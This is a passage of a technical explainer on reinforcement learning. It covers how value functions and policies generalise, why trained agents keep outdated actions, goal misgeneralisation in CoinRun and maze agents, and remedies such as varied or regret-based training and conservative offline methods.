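Park and colleagues separately varied the amount of data used to train the value function and the policy, in 15,488 training runs across eight simulated robot environments. The table gives average scores for three of them. The Walker and Cheetah data come from exploratory behaviour, and in AntMaze a four-legged robot has to cross a large maze to earn any reward.

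| Environment | Value learning | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Walker | SARSA | 94 | 193 | 125 |
| Cheetah | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Cheetah | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| AntMaze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| AntMaze | SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Walker, switching from AWR to DDPG+BC roughly doubled the score, while changing the value-learning method hardly affected it. In Cheetah, both choices mattered. In AntMaze, however, no extraction method could make up for the values that SARSA had learned. DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value-learning method.

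Park and colleagues give three reasons why AWR makes poor use of a good value function. It can only blend recorded actions, so it can't move beyond them to a better one. A few transitions can also dominate the training because their weights are far larger than the rest (e¹⁰ is about 3,000 times e²), and the policy then overfits to them. And because every weight is positive, AWR can make even bad recorded actions more probable.

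### States the agent reaches by itself

A policy can also fit its data well and still fail in new states. To test for this, Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six tasks and then let them continue learning by acting. Meanwhile, they measured how far the agents' actions were from an expert policy's in three sets of states: those in the training data, held-out states from the same dataset, and states the agents reached themselves.

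In many of the tasks, only the error in states the agents reached themselves fell during this further learning. That error was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current offline methods may already learn a policy that is about as good as possible on familiar states, and that performance depends mainly on how the policy generalises to unfamiliar ones.

This measurement alone can't separate the policy from the value function, since the agents updated both while they learned by acting. Another experiment by Park and colleagues comes closer. They kept a trained value function fixed and used it to adjust each action that the policy chose:

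a ← a + β ∇Q(s,a)

Here the gradient is with respect to the action, so the adjustment moves the action in the direction that most increases its estimated value, and β sets the size of the move. The adjustment improved performance in many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. Because the value function determined the direction of each move, it must have contained useful information that the policy had not learned about how to act in those states.

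These results are consistent with the earlier findings on untried actions. SARSA, IQL and contrastive RL all avoid untried actions when they learn values, and all three extraction methods keep the policy close to the recorded actions. Together, these safeguards prevent much of the extrapolation error that ruined the Hopper agents. Once a method has them, the policy often becomes the main obstacle.

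Value errors can still limit performance, especially when reward is rare and far away. They did so in AntMaze and in the mazes of Kang and colleagues, where agents reached more goals once value estimates on one side of a wall had less effect on those on the other. By contrast, Shan and colleagues' better critic helped language models only modestly.

### One set of features for two tasks

The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their network, which is common when agents learn from images. In *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue that sharing a network can make the policy overfit, because predicting a state's value often takes more information than choosing the right action.

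Their example is Ninja, another Procgen game, in which the goal is always to the right. Two levels begin with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs but have different backgrounds. A trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. It should go right at the start of both, but the values of the two starting states differ. With a reward of 10 at the goal and γ = 0.99, for example, they would be about 7.9 and 6.1. Nothing in the first image shows how long the level is, so the critic can get both values right only by memorising an identifying detail such as the background colour. If the actor uses the same features, it can start to depend on the background too.

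To test whether memorised values harm the policy, Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels. Agents trained on more levels did better on new ones, but their critics fitted the training values less accurately. We would expect this if memorised values harmed the policy. But adding levels would improve the policy and make the values harder to fit even if neither affected the other, so the correlation is weak evidence of harm.

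Giving the actor and critic separate networks doesn't solve the problem on its own. Raileanu and Fergus cite an experiment by Cobbe and colleagues in which separate networks did drastically worse even on the training levels and showed no sign of progress in many tasks. Policy-gradient updates are noisy, and an actor that learns from images seems to need the steadier signal from predicting values to develop useful features, even though the critic can also mislead it.

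Raileanu and Fergus therefore trained a separate critic and had the policy network predict the advantage of each action. The advantage depends less than the value does on how much of the level remains, so learning to predict it is less likely to make the network memorise the background. They trained this agent, called DAAC, on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games. On a scale where PPO scores 100, DAAC scored 131 on the training levels and 162 on new ones. PPG, a rival method that partly separates the two networks, scored higher on the training levels (145) but lower on new ones (152).

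In the four games tested, DAAC did better on new levels than two variants of it. One variant kept the separate critic, but its policy network predicted the value instead of the advantage. The other used a single network to predict both the value and the advantage. Both the separate critic and the advantage prediction therefore contributed to DAAC's results on new levels. But DAAC also did better on the training levels, so part of its benefit came from learning the games better rather than generalising better.

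DAAC's separate critic still appeared to memorise how many steps remained in a level, but the policy generalised well. This supports the idea that a critic's overfitting does the most harm when the policy shares its features.

### How widely each kind of training generalises

The two kinds of training also differ in how far their updates spread. Lyle and colleagues measured a narrower spread in a separate value network than in policy networks, and they attribute the difference to the order in which temporal-difference learning corrects its errors.

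An example is a world with two states that lead to each other and a table that stores their values. We can split the errors in the two estimates into a part common to both states and a difference between them. With Monte Carlo targets, both parts shrink at the same rate, which we can set to 1. With temporal-difference targets, the common part shrinks at a rate of 1 − γ and the difference at a rate of 1 + γ. For γ = 0.99, the rates are 0.01 and 1.99, so the agent corrects the difference about 200 times faster than the common part.

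In larger worlds, too, temporal-difference learning picks up sharp differences between successive states before it picks up the broad pattern of the values. A network trained early on such targets learns features that separate neighbouring states, and these features can persist. Lyle and colleagues demonstrated this by training networks first on a rapidly varying function and then on the value function of a simple driving task. The networks did poorly on states between the training states.

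A similar effect appeared in Atari games. In games with frequent rewards, an update to a trained DQN changed its output in other states less than an update to an untrained network did. Without reward, the targets have no sharp differences, and updates still changed the output in many other states.

Critic training can also narrow the actor's generalisation. Early in training on several Procgen games, updates spread further in DAAC's actor, which receives no critic updates, than in PPO's shared network. Lyle and colleagues also trained new networks to copy either the actions or the values of trained Atari agents. The networks that copied actions were less sensitive to small changes to the image than those that copied values, although both were less sensitive than the original agents.

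Lyle and colleagues' result is compatible with the earlier case of values leaking through walls, where temporal-difference training spread errors further than Monte Carlo training did. They measured how much a single update directly changes the output in other states, whereas the errors in the earlier case spread from state to state through the targets. A network can pass an error along a chain of targets even if each update directly changes the output in few other states.

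Wider generalisation helps an agent cope with obstacles in a new level, but it also lets it run competently to the wrong place. Policy-gradient training may therefore make capability failures less likely and goal misgeneralisation more likely. Lyle and colleagues didn't test which proxies their agents followed.

### A critic that always outputs zero

Evidence that critics affect how policies generalise also comes from robotics. In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train several large models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They trained the models mostly on simulated tasks and tested them on similar tasks and on tasks with changed images, instructions or conditions.

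With an ordinary critic, performance in the changed conditions fell late in training. Fei and colleagues then fixed the critic's output at 0 for every observation throughout training. When the two kinds of policy performed about equally well on familiar tasks, those trained with the fixed critic did better in the changed conditions. Fei and colleagues show this only as training curves and say that overfitting "may be linked to the critic model".

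With V = 0, the advantage is a discounted sum of later rewards. If success earns 1 and failure 0, each step of a successful attempt has a positive advantage and each step of a failed one has an advantage of 0. Setting V = 0 also prevents the critic from supplying misleading advantages and from changing any features it shares with the policy. The experiment doesn't show which of these two effects explains the improvement.

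It also doesn't follow that robots should learn without critics. Fei and colleagues built a critic that receives several recent frames instead of one and also learns to predict the next observation in compressed form. They report these success rates, in percent, for two robot models, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT:

| Model | Critic in training | Familiar tasks | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 90.9 | 49.3 |
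| π0.5 | New | 91.9 | 64.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None (GRPO) | 94.1 | 60.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Ordinary | 97.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | New | 99.0 | 77.9 |

For π0.5, the new critic barely changed performance on familiar tasks but raised it by 15 percentage points in changed conditions. For OpenVLA-OFT, training with an ordinary critic worked much better than GRPO, which doesn't use one. The critic doesn't choose the robot's movements in these tests, so its effect must have come through training.

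A critic's proxy seems to have led directly to a bad action on a real robot arm. In a cloth-folding task, policies trained with a single-frame critic tended to push the gripper into the table until the motors stalled. Fei and colleagues explain that a successful grasp requires lowering the gripper to table height, so a critic given only one image can't distinguish useful contact with the table from harmful contact. The new critic gave lower values to frames with collisions, and policies trained with it hardly ever hit the table. This explanation is plausible, but the two critics also differed in size and architecture, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing history was the cause.

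In CoinRun, the critic's proxy could not have changed the advantages, because the coin and the wall were always together in training. But the robot could press against the table during training without completing the task. A critic that based its value estimates on the gripper's height could therefore give a useless action a positive advantage, which would train the policy to repeat it.

### What to expect from each agent

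A trained agent's behaviour in a new situation depends on which of its networks is wrong there and which one it uses to act. In the table, a policy is right if it favours the best action, and a value function is right if it ranks the available actions correctly. Either network can be right in one situation and wrong in another.

| Policy | Value function | Q-learning | Actor-critic (PPO) | Planning agent | No critic (GRPO) |
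|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Takes the best action | Takes the best action | Takes the best action | Takes the best action; has no value function |
| Right | Wrong | Cannot occur, as the values determine the policy | Takes the best action and ignores the wrong values | May reject the best action for an overvalued one | Does not apply |
| Wrong | Right | Cannot occur, as the values determine the policy | Continues with the old action | May correct the policy if the search includes the best action | Continues with the old action; has no value function |
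| Wrong | Wrong | Takes the overvalued action | Continues with the old action, even if the critic favours another, as in CoinRun | Usually takes a bad action, unless the search reaches states with accurate values | Does not apply |

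## Why does further training not always remove the old action?

The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because its training had ended before the coin moved. An agent that continues to train gets new evidence with every action, which is often enough to make it stop taking an action that no longer earns reward.

### When fresh experience is enough

Suppose an agent values an action at 1, but the action now earns nothing and ends the episode. With a step size of 0.1, each trial multiplies the estimate by 0.9, so it drops below 0.1 after 22 trials. A greedy agent that values another action at 0.3 switches to it after 12 trials.

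Further training can remove the old action only if the agent keeps meeting the situation where that action no longer earns reward. An offline agent never does, because it doesn't act. Updates in similar states must also not push the action's estimated value back up. Suppose each unrewarded trial lowers the estimate by 10%, and between trials the agent makes ten updates in similar states where the action still earns 1. If each of those updates moves the estimate 5% of the way back towards 1, the estimate eventually cycles between 0.78 and 0.87, however long training continues.

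*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes such side effects, which it calls churn, in both value and policy networks.

### Values the agent no longer checks

An agent that has settled on one action rarely visits the states that other actions lead to, so it rarely corrects their values. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that this can keep an agent on the worse action forever.

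In their examples, the agent chooses once between a left and a right path. Each path has two states, and the agent receives a reward when it leaves each one. The left path always earns a total of 0 and the right path a total of 2. The value function must assign the same value to the first state on the left and the second on the right. The first state on the right and the second on the left share another value.

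The agent fits its values to the states on its current path, then chooses the path whose first state has the higher value, and repeats the process. Only the order of the rewards differs between the examples:

| Rewards on the left | Rewards on the right | Estimates while going left (left, right) | Estimates while going right (left, right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 3, −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | Keeps whichever path it is on |
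| 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | Always ends up on the left |
| −1, 1 | −1, 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | Switches back and forth forever |

In the second example, an agent on the right-hand path correctly learns that the last state there is worth 3. The first state on the left shares this value, so the agent switches to the left. There it learns that the last state is worth −1. The first state on the right now shares that value, so the agent never goes back, even though its estimates for the states it visits are exactly correct.

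Trying both paths helps in only one of the first two examples. In the first, an agent that initially goes right more than a quarter of the time ends up going right. In the second, the left path looks better by 1 however often the agent has tried each path.

These values come from complete returns, so bootstrapping isn't the cause. Young and Sutton report that the problem also occurs with bootstrapping and with neural networks. They designed their examples to produce it, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs in practice.

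### A confident policy changes slowly

A policy-gradient agent has a further difficulty. Suppose it chooses between an old and a new action and takes the old one with probability π. The average gradient of its reward with respect to the log-odds of the old action is

π(1 − π)(r_old − r_new)

where r_old and r_new are the average rewards of the two actions. If the new action earns 1 more than the old one, the gradient has a size of 0.25 at π = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at π = 0.99, which is about 25 times smaller. The table shows how many average updates with a step size of 0.1 it takes to bring the old action down to a probability of 0.5:

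| Initial probability of the old action | Size of the gradient | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | about 130 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 1,080 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | about 10,100 |

The agent learns slowly because it rarely tries the new action. Suppose the old action earns 0, the new one earns 1, and the agent takes the new one in 1% of trials. If the critic correctly predicts the average return of 0.01, the old action has an advantage of −0.01 and the new one has an advantage of 0.99. About 99% of the average change in the policy then comes from the 1% of trials in which the agent takes the new action.

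A critic that still predicts the old reward of 1 doesn't speed this up. Each trial of the old action now has an advantage of −1, but the gradient of its log-probability contains a factor of 1 − π, which is 0.01. The average change is the same as before.

If neither the old action nor the new one earns reward, the average gradient is 0, so further training does not, on average, make the old action less likely.

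### Removing the reward after long training

Psychologists have long tested whether animals continue with an action after its outcome loses value. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes how an experimenter might train a rat to work for food, feed it until it is full, and then measure whether it keeps taking the action when no food follows. A rat under goal-directed control should stop because it no longer wants the food, while a rat under habitual control should continue because nothing has devalued the action itself. A PPO actor resembles the rat under habitual control because it stores action probabilities without recording which outcome made each action worthwhile.

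In an omission test, the learner can keep learning after the reward disappears. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes one for an artificial agent with two actions. In the first phase, pressing a lever has a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, and the alternative always earns 0.1. This phase lasts between 100 and 2,000 trials, to test the effect of overtraining. In the second phase of 750 trials, the lever earns nothing and the alternative earns 0.1 or 1.1 with equal probability.

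We can apply the gradient formula to this design. The lever is better by 0.4 on average in the first phase and worse by 0.6 in the second. For a policy with a single parameter, an initial probability of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, average updates give these probabilities of pressing the lever:

| Length of first phase | At the end of the first phase | After 750 trials without reward |
|---|---|---|
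| 100 trials | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 trials | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 trials | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Extending the first phase from 1,000 to 2,000 trials barely changes the policy, but it determines whether the agent later mostly abandons the lever or almost always presses it. A value table wouldn't show this effect, because its estimate for the lever would stay near 0.5 however long the first phase lasted, then fall below 0.1 after about 16 unrewarded presses. These calculations are for the simplest possible learners, and a deep network could behave differently because its updates also spread between states.

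### Preferences left over from an earlier goal

The agent in the lever example receives evidence against the old action, but Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences that their later training gave them little reason to change.

One score per object was enough to predict 89.73% of the agents' held-out choices, excluding near-ties. This figure covers 298 agents, most of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The evidence on leftover preferences comes from the 108 agents that trained without the second object.

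Brown and Young tested whether early preferences persisted by comparing agents whose training differed only in the colour or shape of the first goal. Features that had appeared only in the first goal still scored much higher than they did in agents that had never trained on them. For example, an agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds.

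When the two goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew and the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Swapping the order of the goals could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

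A small linear model reproduces this pattern. Each colour and shape has a weight that starts at 0, and an object's score is the sum of its two weights. In each stage, gradient descent fits the score of the current goal to 1.

If the first goal is a red cross, red and cross each end at 0.5. If the next goal is a black cross, its score starts at 0.5 because of the cross, leaving an error of 0.5. Gradient descent divides this equally, so cross rises to 0.75 and black to 0.25. Red remains at 0.5, because the second goal isn't red and its updates never change that weight. Other sequences give different results:

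| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red ring, then black cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After training on a red cross and then a black cross, the agent prefers red alone to black alone, even though only black earned reward in the second stage. It also scores a red cross at 1.25 and a black cross, its current goal, at 1. More training on black crosses changes nothing because their score already matches the reward, so the error is 0.

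Brown and Young's own model follows the same principle. If training on a goal runs to convergence, the model's weights w change to

w + [(1/τ − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here φ lists the goal's features, S is the saliency matrix, and τ is the strength of a term that discourages excessive confidence. The bracketed expression measures how far the goal's score is from its target of 1/τ, and the weights change only as much as needed to reach that target. The linear example is the special case in which all features are equally salient, training on one feature doesn't affect another, and τ is 1.

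In the real agents, black was much less salient than red or cross, possibly because the maze walls were also black. If we use the fitted strengths of 4.5 for red, 8.9 for cross and 1.6 for black, and ignore effects between features, red ends at 0.34 and black at 0.05.

Brown and Young also tested a version of the model that used only the last stage. Its prediction error was 0.204, compared with 0.151 for the full model and 0.368 for random guessing. A version that included both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. The evidence that earlier goals have a lasting effect on preferences is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the first goal matters more than later ones.

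The 108 agents trained in mazes without a second object never had the chance to go to the old goal and learn that it no longer earned reward. In the model, training with an unrewarded object in the maze can lower the value of that object's features, but the effect is proportional to the probability that the agent goes to the object. The effect therefore shrinks as the agent learns to avoid the object, and some of the old preference can remain.

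Brown and Young note that much longer training might weaken early preferences. Each agent usually recovered quickly when its goal changed, so the networks could still learn even though the preferences remained.

### What early training does to the network

Early training can also affect which features a network uses to solve later tasks. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) started with image classifiers, where an agent's changing behaviour couldn't affect the results. They altered the training data for the first 1,000 passes, for example by using wrong labels and gradually correcting them. They then trained on the complete, correct data for another 1,500 passes. The classifiers ended with almost normal accuracy on the training images, but their accuracy on new images was clearly lower than normal.

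Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features if they are good enough for the new data, instead of learning better ones. To test this, they froze the features learned in a first stage of training and measured how accurately a simple classifier could perform the final task with them. Features that gave an accuracy of around 30% did little harm to later learning, but those that gave around 60% led to a marked drop in the network's final accuracy on new images.

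This result is also evidence against a general loss of flexibility as the main cause, because the networks with the least useful early features recovered well. It suggests that in reinforcement learning, a proxy could be particularly persistent if it still works some of the time.

The evidence from agents is less direct. Igl and colleagues periodically trained a new network to copy a PPO agent's policy and values, then continued training the copy. This improved performance in several games. In Climber, a Procgen game, it improved performance on new levels but not on training levels, as we would expect if the old network had kept poor features.

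In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested a more extreme case of early overfitting. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with Soft Actor-Critic, which stores and reuses past experience. After the agent had collected 100 steps of experience, they updated it 100,000 times on those steps, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after nearly a million new steps.

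Such a failure need not come from poor data, although an agent that behaves badly may never encounter anything useful. In a second experiment, Nikishin and colleagues took the experience of an agent that had failed after making nine updates per step and gave it to a newly initialised agent, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failed agent's data had therefore been good enough to learn from, at least in combination with the new agent's own experience.

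This result is consistent with Ostrovski and colleagues' finding that passive agents learn badly from another agent's data, because the new agent here also acted and could correct its own mistakes. The passive agents in that study also did much better when some of the data came from their own play.

### When the network can no longer learn

Loss of plasticity means that a network can no longer improve as effectively as a newly initialised one. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with PPO on a simulated ant-like robot that had to walk forwards. They changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so it had to adjust how it walked. The agent did well until the first change, then performed worse and worse as the changes continued.

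The ant's performance also collapsed when the friction never changed. It improved for about 3 million steps, then declined, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Most of the network's units became inactive during the experiment, and the units' outputs became less diverse. A network can therefore lose plasticity even when the environment doesn't change.

Loss of plasticity can prevent an agent from learning a replacement for an old action, but it doesn't necessarily preserve the old action. The ant, for example, lost even the walk it had already learned. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, learned the new goal but kept the old preference. Brown and Young consider their results consistent with loss of plasticity, but the linear example shows that old preferences can persist without it.

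Researchers still do not agree on what causes the loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) claims to identify two causal mechanisms theoretically. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) finds that in PPO agents with continuous actions, the loss depends significantly on the policy's standard deviation, which determines how widely the agent varies its actions.

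### Policies that keep changing

Q-learning agents can still change their behaviour surprisingly often. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the action with the highest estimated value changed in agents learning Atari games. In a typical DQN agent, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. They also asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

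If each update changes the preferred action in 10% of states, an agent that makes 10 million updates changes its preferred action a million times in the average state. Late in training, when performance had stopped improving, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states. Most of these changes therefore do not improve the policy, and an action that stops being preferred after one update can become preferred again after another.

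Schaul and colleagues found similar rates when they kept the source of the data fixed or replaced bootstrapped targets with Monte Carlo returns. The rate dropped sharply only when they froze most of the network and trained a linear function on top. They think the most likely cause is noisy updates to deep networks.

Churn can help an agent abandon an old action by making it try others. In many games, DoubleDQN agents learned well even without deliberate random moves. When Schaul and colleagues also reduced churn by letting an older copy of the network choose the actions, performance collapsed in most games.

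But churn is less likely to displace an action that the agent values far above the others. Schaul and colleagues found less churn where the gap between the highest and second-highest action-value estimates was larger, and a learning method that widened these gaps reduced churn substantially. An old action with a greatly inflated value estimate could therefore survive many updates that change the agent's choices elsewhere.

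Their measurements also don't carry over directly to an actor such as PPO's. In Q-learning, a tiny change in two nearly equal value estimates can make the agent switch entirely from one action to another. But if a policy takes the old action with probability 0.99, reducing that action's log-odds by 0.5 only lowers its probability to 0.984.

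## What makes such actions less likely?

The CoinRun agent ignored the coin because running to the end of the level had always earned the same reward. The simplest remedy is to train it on levels where running to the end doesn't earn that reward.

### More varied training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels that differed in how often the coin was in a random place. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past it in test levels, and higher percentages helped more.

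The two-weight policy suggests why so few levels make a difference, even though the other 98% still reward running to the end. Suppose the agent has trained until its log-odds in the usual state are 5, and from then on 2% of objects are coins elsewhere. The agent has little left to learn in the usual state, where the average gradient, π(1 − π), is only 0.0066. It approaches a coin elsewhere with probability 0.62, which gives a gradient of 0.235, about 35 times as large. The rare coins therefore supply about 42% of the growth in the coin's weight, and their share rises as training continues.

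But these updates never lower the location weight, because the location feature is 0 when the coin is elsewhere. The agent learns to approach the coin but would still go to the coin's usual place if it were empty. To unlearn that, it needs situations in which going there loses it reward, as when it runs past the coin in a CoinRun level.

How much variety an agent needs depends on the environment. Langosco and colleagues tried cheese regions from size 1 to size 16 in their maze experiments, and agents relied on location until the region was quite large. But in Shah and colleagues' replication of CoinRun, an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. One possible reason is that a maze agent heading for the corner still ends up near the cheese, while a CoinRun agent that runs past a coin has to turn back for it.

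Training must also vary the right features. Langosco and colleagues' original training levels already differed in layout and obstacles, which taught the agent to get through new levels but not to look for the coin. The designer therefore has to guess which proxy the agent might learn.

Varying the levels from the start is probably better than adding variety later. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first goal after 3 million steps of training on a second one. This evidence is indirect, because Brown and Young replaced the goal instead of varying its surroundings. They also found that agents trained on more colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object afterwards, so varying the goal itself may broaden a preference without correcting it.

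### Training on levels with high regret

A designer who can't guess the proxy can have an algorithm search for levels in which the agent does badly. Low return alone is a poor guide, because some levels offer little reward to any policy. A better measure is regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level θ and the return of the agent's policy π:

Regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

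The maximum is over all policies π′. The corridor agent that always goes right loses only 0.1% of the achievable return on average, because the coin is rarely at the left end. When the coin is there, the agent loses all of the achievable return, so an algorithm that selects levels by regret would train the agent on those levels.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares the two training objectives mathematically. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and training ends with some policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the proxy and the true goal conflict in at most a fraction ε of the training levels, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly in every level. If they conflict in a fraction β of the deployment levels, and pursuing the proxy there can reduce the return by more than C, this policy loses more than βC of return on average. The theorem shows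 only that such a policy exists. Another policy with the same average return may pursue the true goal.

The objective of minimax regret training is to minimise the policy's highest regret over all levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, this minimum is 0, because a single policy can in principle act optimally in every level. A policy within ε of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it encounters in deployment.

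This guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The designer can generate levels that separate the proxy from the goal, and the space of training levels includes those the agent will meet later.
- The reward is correct in these unusual levels.
- The algorithm finds the levels with the highest regret. If it falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.
- Training actually gets within ε of the minimum.

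To test how far real algorithms meet these conditions, the researchers built three small grid worlds. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner of a maze, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the proportion of training levels in which the proxy and the goal differed, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed a proportion of about 10% in the corner and key worlds and about 1% in the dish world, so the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is not a general rule.

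The researchers compared this with two algorithms that select levels by regret. PLR⊥ estimates the agent's regret in many levels, stores those with the highest estimates and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner world, both worked when the proxy and the goal differed in only 1% of levels. ACCEL remained robust in all three worlds even when they differed in only 1 in 100,000 levels, but only if a separate program calculated the best possible return in each level.

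Without such a program, the algorithms used the highest return the agent had ever obtained in the level as their estimate of the best possible return. They can then miss levels where the agent's regret is high. If the best possible return is 1, but the agent has never obtained more than 0.2 and averages 0.2, its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is 0.8. In Keys and Chests, where agents rarely obtained a high return by chance in the unusual levels, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

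The algorithms also failed when the unusual levels never occurred in training, unless ACCEL's changes could create them. Another drawback of the search is that it uses part of the agent's experience to estimate regret.

Sometimes the designer can generate such levels but has no reward for them. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model's judgements instead. They trained a maze agent for two thirds of its 75 million steps, then showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of its behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's responses identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of about 1,800 pairs, and fitted a reward model to its choices. The agent completed its training in the original mazes,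 with the reward model providing its reward.

For seven sizes of goal region, the agent then earned more in test mazes than one trained on the original reward, and for three others it earned about the same. It gained nothing when the region had size 1. The cheese was always in the corner in those training mazes, so going there also scored well under the reward model. Even a better reward can't correct a proxy if the proxy and the goal coincide in every training state.

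### Two value estimates instead of one

Varied training also helps value functions, as random starts did for the Amidar agent. But an offline agent can't collect new experience, and taking a maximum over uncertain estimates produces a bias even in familiar states. Two kinds of target reduce that bias by using two value functions, Q₁ and Q₂.

A double estimator, the idea behind Double DQN, uses this target:

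r + γ Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′,a′)

The more pessimistic alternative, clipped double Q-learning, takes the lower of the two estimates for each action:

r + γ max min[Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′)]

Recall the agent that could go to state X, which has three actions worth 0, or to state Y, which has one action worth 0.3. If all estimates have independent errors between −1 and 1, the two states appear to be worth the following on average:

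| Target | State X (true value 0) | State Y (true value 0.3) | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value function | 0.50 | 0.30 | X |
| Double estimator | 0.00 | 0.30 | Y |
| Minimum of two | 0.09 | −0.03 | X |

Taking the minimum estimate removes most of the overestimation in X, but it underestimates Y so much that the agent still chooses wrongly. Pessimism lowers a state's estimated value most when the agent has few actions there, because the maximum over actions then offsets less of the reduction.

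Many researchers still prefer the minimum of the two networks' estimates because an underestimated action tends not to be selected when the maximum is taken over actions, so the error spreads less. Fujimoto and colleagues add that the two networks tend to disagree most where data are scarce, so the minimum also steers the agent away from unfamiliar states. They control how pessimistic the agent is by giving the lower estimate a weight of λ and the higher one 1 − λ.

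Zhang and colleagues express the same idea as a lower confidence bound:

Q_LB = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) − ½β|Q₁ − Q₂|

They set β = 1, which makes this equal to the lower of the two estimates. Their method shifts the action in the target slightly in the direction that raises the bound, and they report that this improved two existing offline methods.

All of these estimators depend on the two functions having different errors. In the straight-line example, two lines fitted to the same three recorded actions are identical. Both give the untried action a = 1 a value of 0.61, so neither a double estimator nor a minimum changes the estimate.

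### Staying close to the recorded actions

An offline agent can avoid such errors by not considering untried actions at all. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Fujimoto and colleagues developed after the failures on Hopper, uses the ordinary Q-learning update with one restriction:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)], with the maximum only over actions a′ recorded in s′

In the straight-line example, the agent then picks a = 0.4 and earns 0.24, close to the best possible 0.25.

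Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, when values are stored in a table, this method learns the best policy that uses only recorded actions, which is at least as good as the policy that collected the data. The proof requires a deterministic environment and data that include an action taken from every recorded state, unless the episode ends there.

With continuous actions, an agent rarely encounters the same state twice. The deep version, BCQ, therefore trains a generative network to propose actions similar to those recorded in comparable states. Another network can adjust each proposal by up to Φ, and the agent takes the adjusted action with the highest estimated value. BCQ imitates the data when there is one proposal and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning when there are many proposals and Φ is large.

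On simulated robots, BCQ was the only method tested that matched or outperformed the policy that generated the data in every task, and its value estimates remained stable. In one task, the data came from an expert that chose random actions 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ did much better than this expert. With clean expert data, plain imitation worked best.

The drawback is that the agent also avoids good actions that are missing from the data. Suppose the recorded actions in the straight-line example were 0.1 and 0.9, each worth 0.09. An agent restricted to these two actions could never find the best action, 0.5, which is worth almost three times as much.

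### Lowering the values of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lets the agent consider any action but trains the value function to rate unseen ones low. In a simple form, it minimises

½[Q(s,a) − target]² + α[Q(s,ã) − Q(s,a)]

where a is the recorded action and ã is an action that the current policy would choose. The added term lowers the value of ã and raises that of a.

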